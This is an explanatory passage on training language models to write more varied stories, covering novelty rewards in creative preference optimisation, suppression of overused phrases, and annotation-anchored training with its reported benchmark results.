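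Creative preference optimisation (CrPO), by Ismayilzada and colleagues, rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. The formula for typicality bias shows how sensitive such a reward can be to its weight. Suppose a builder measures surprise as the negative logarithm of a text's probability under the reference model, and adds c points of reward for each unit of it. The exponent on that probability becomes 1 + (α − c)/β. At α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a c of 0.5 cancels the bias. At 0.6 the exponent is zero, so the reference model has no influence and only the quality score keeps the policy from producing nonsense. Above 0.6 the policy favours improbable text. It would be safer to measure novelty by how much a story's plot differs from those of the policy's other stories, and to reward it only in stories that readers or a reward model already rate as good.

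Developers can also train a model to avoid particular habits. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a method by Paech and colleagues that does this for overused words and phrases. It suppressed about 90% of them and lowered quality by less than 1%.

Springer and colleagues change the first stage of training to preserve the base model's variety. In annotation-anchored training, another language model labels passages of the training text with short tags for features such as topic, location and characters. The new model learns to write the tags before each passage. During imitation training, it also sees tags for the example answers but learns only from the answers, so the way it chooses tags changes little. When it later writes a story, it first picks tags, such as Baghdad for the location, and then writes a story to fit them.

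In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between ordinary imitation training and the base model. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for ordinary training. At a given level of variety, a language-model judge rated its stories about as highly as those of ordinary models, or higher, though no people judged them. The main drawback is that the builder has to train a model from the beginning on tagged text, because most of the benefit disappeared without that first stage. The team also did not add preference training after imitation training, and that step could narrow the choice of tags again.

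A builder who starts from a finished model could apply the idea by collecting settings, characters and conflicts from a large library of published fiction and having a program put a random combination into each prompt. The variety would come from the library, and comparisons between stories with the same combination would train the reward model on differences in the writing without training it to prefer particular story elements, such as a lighthouse setting.
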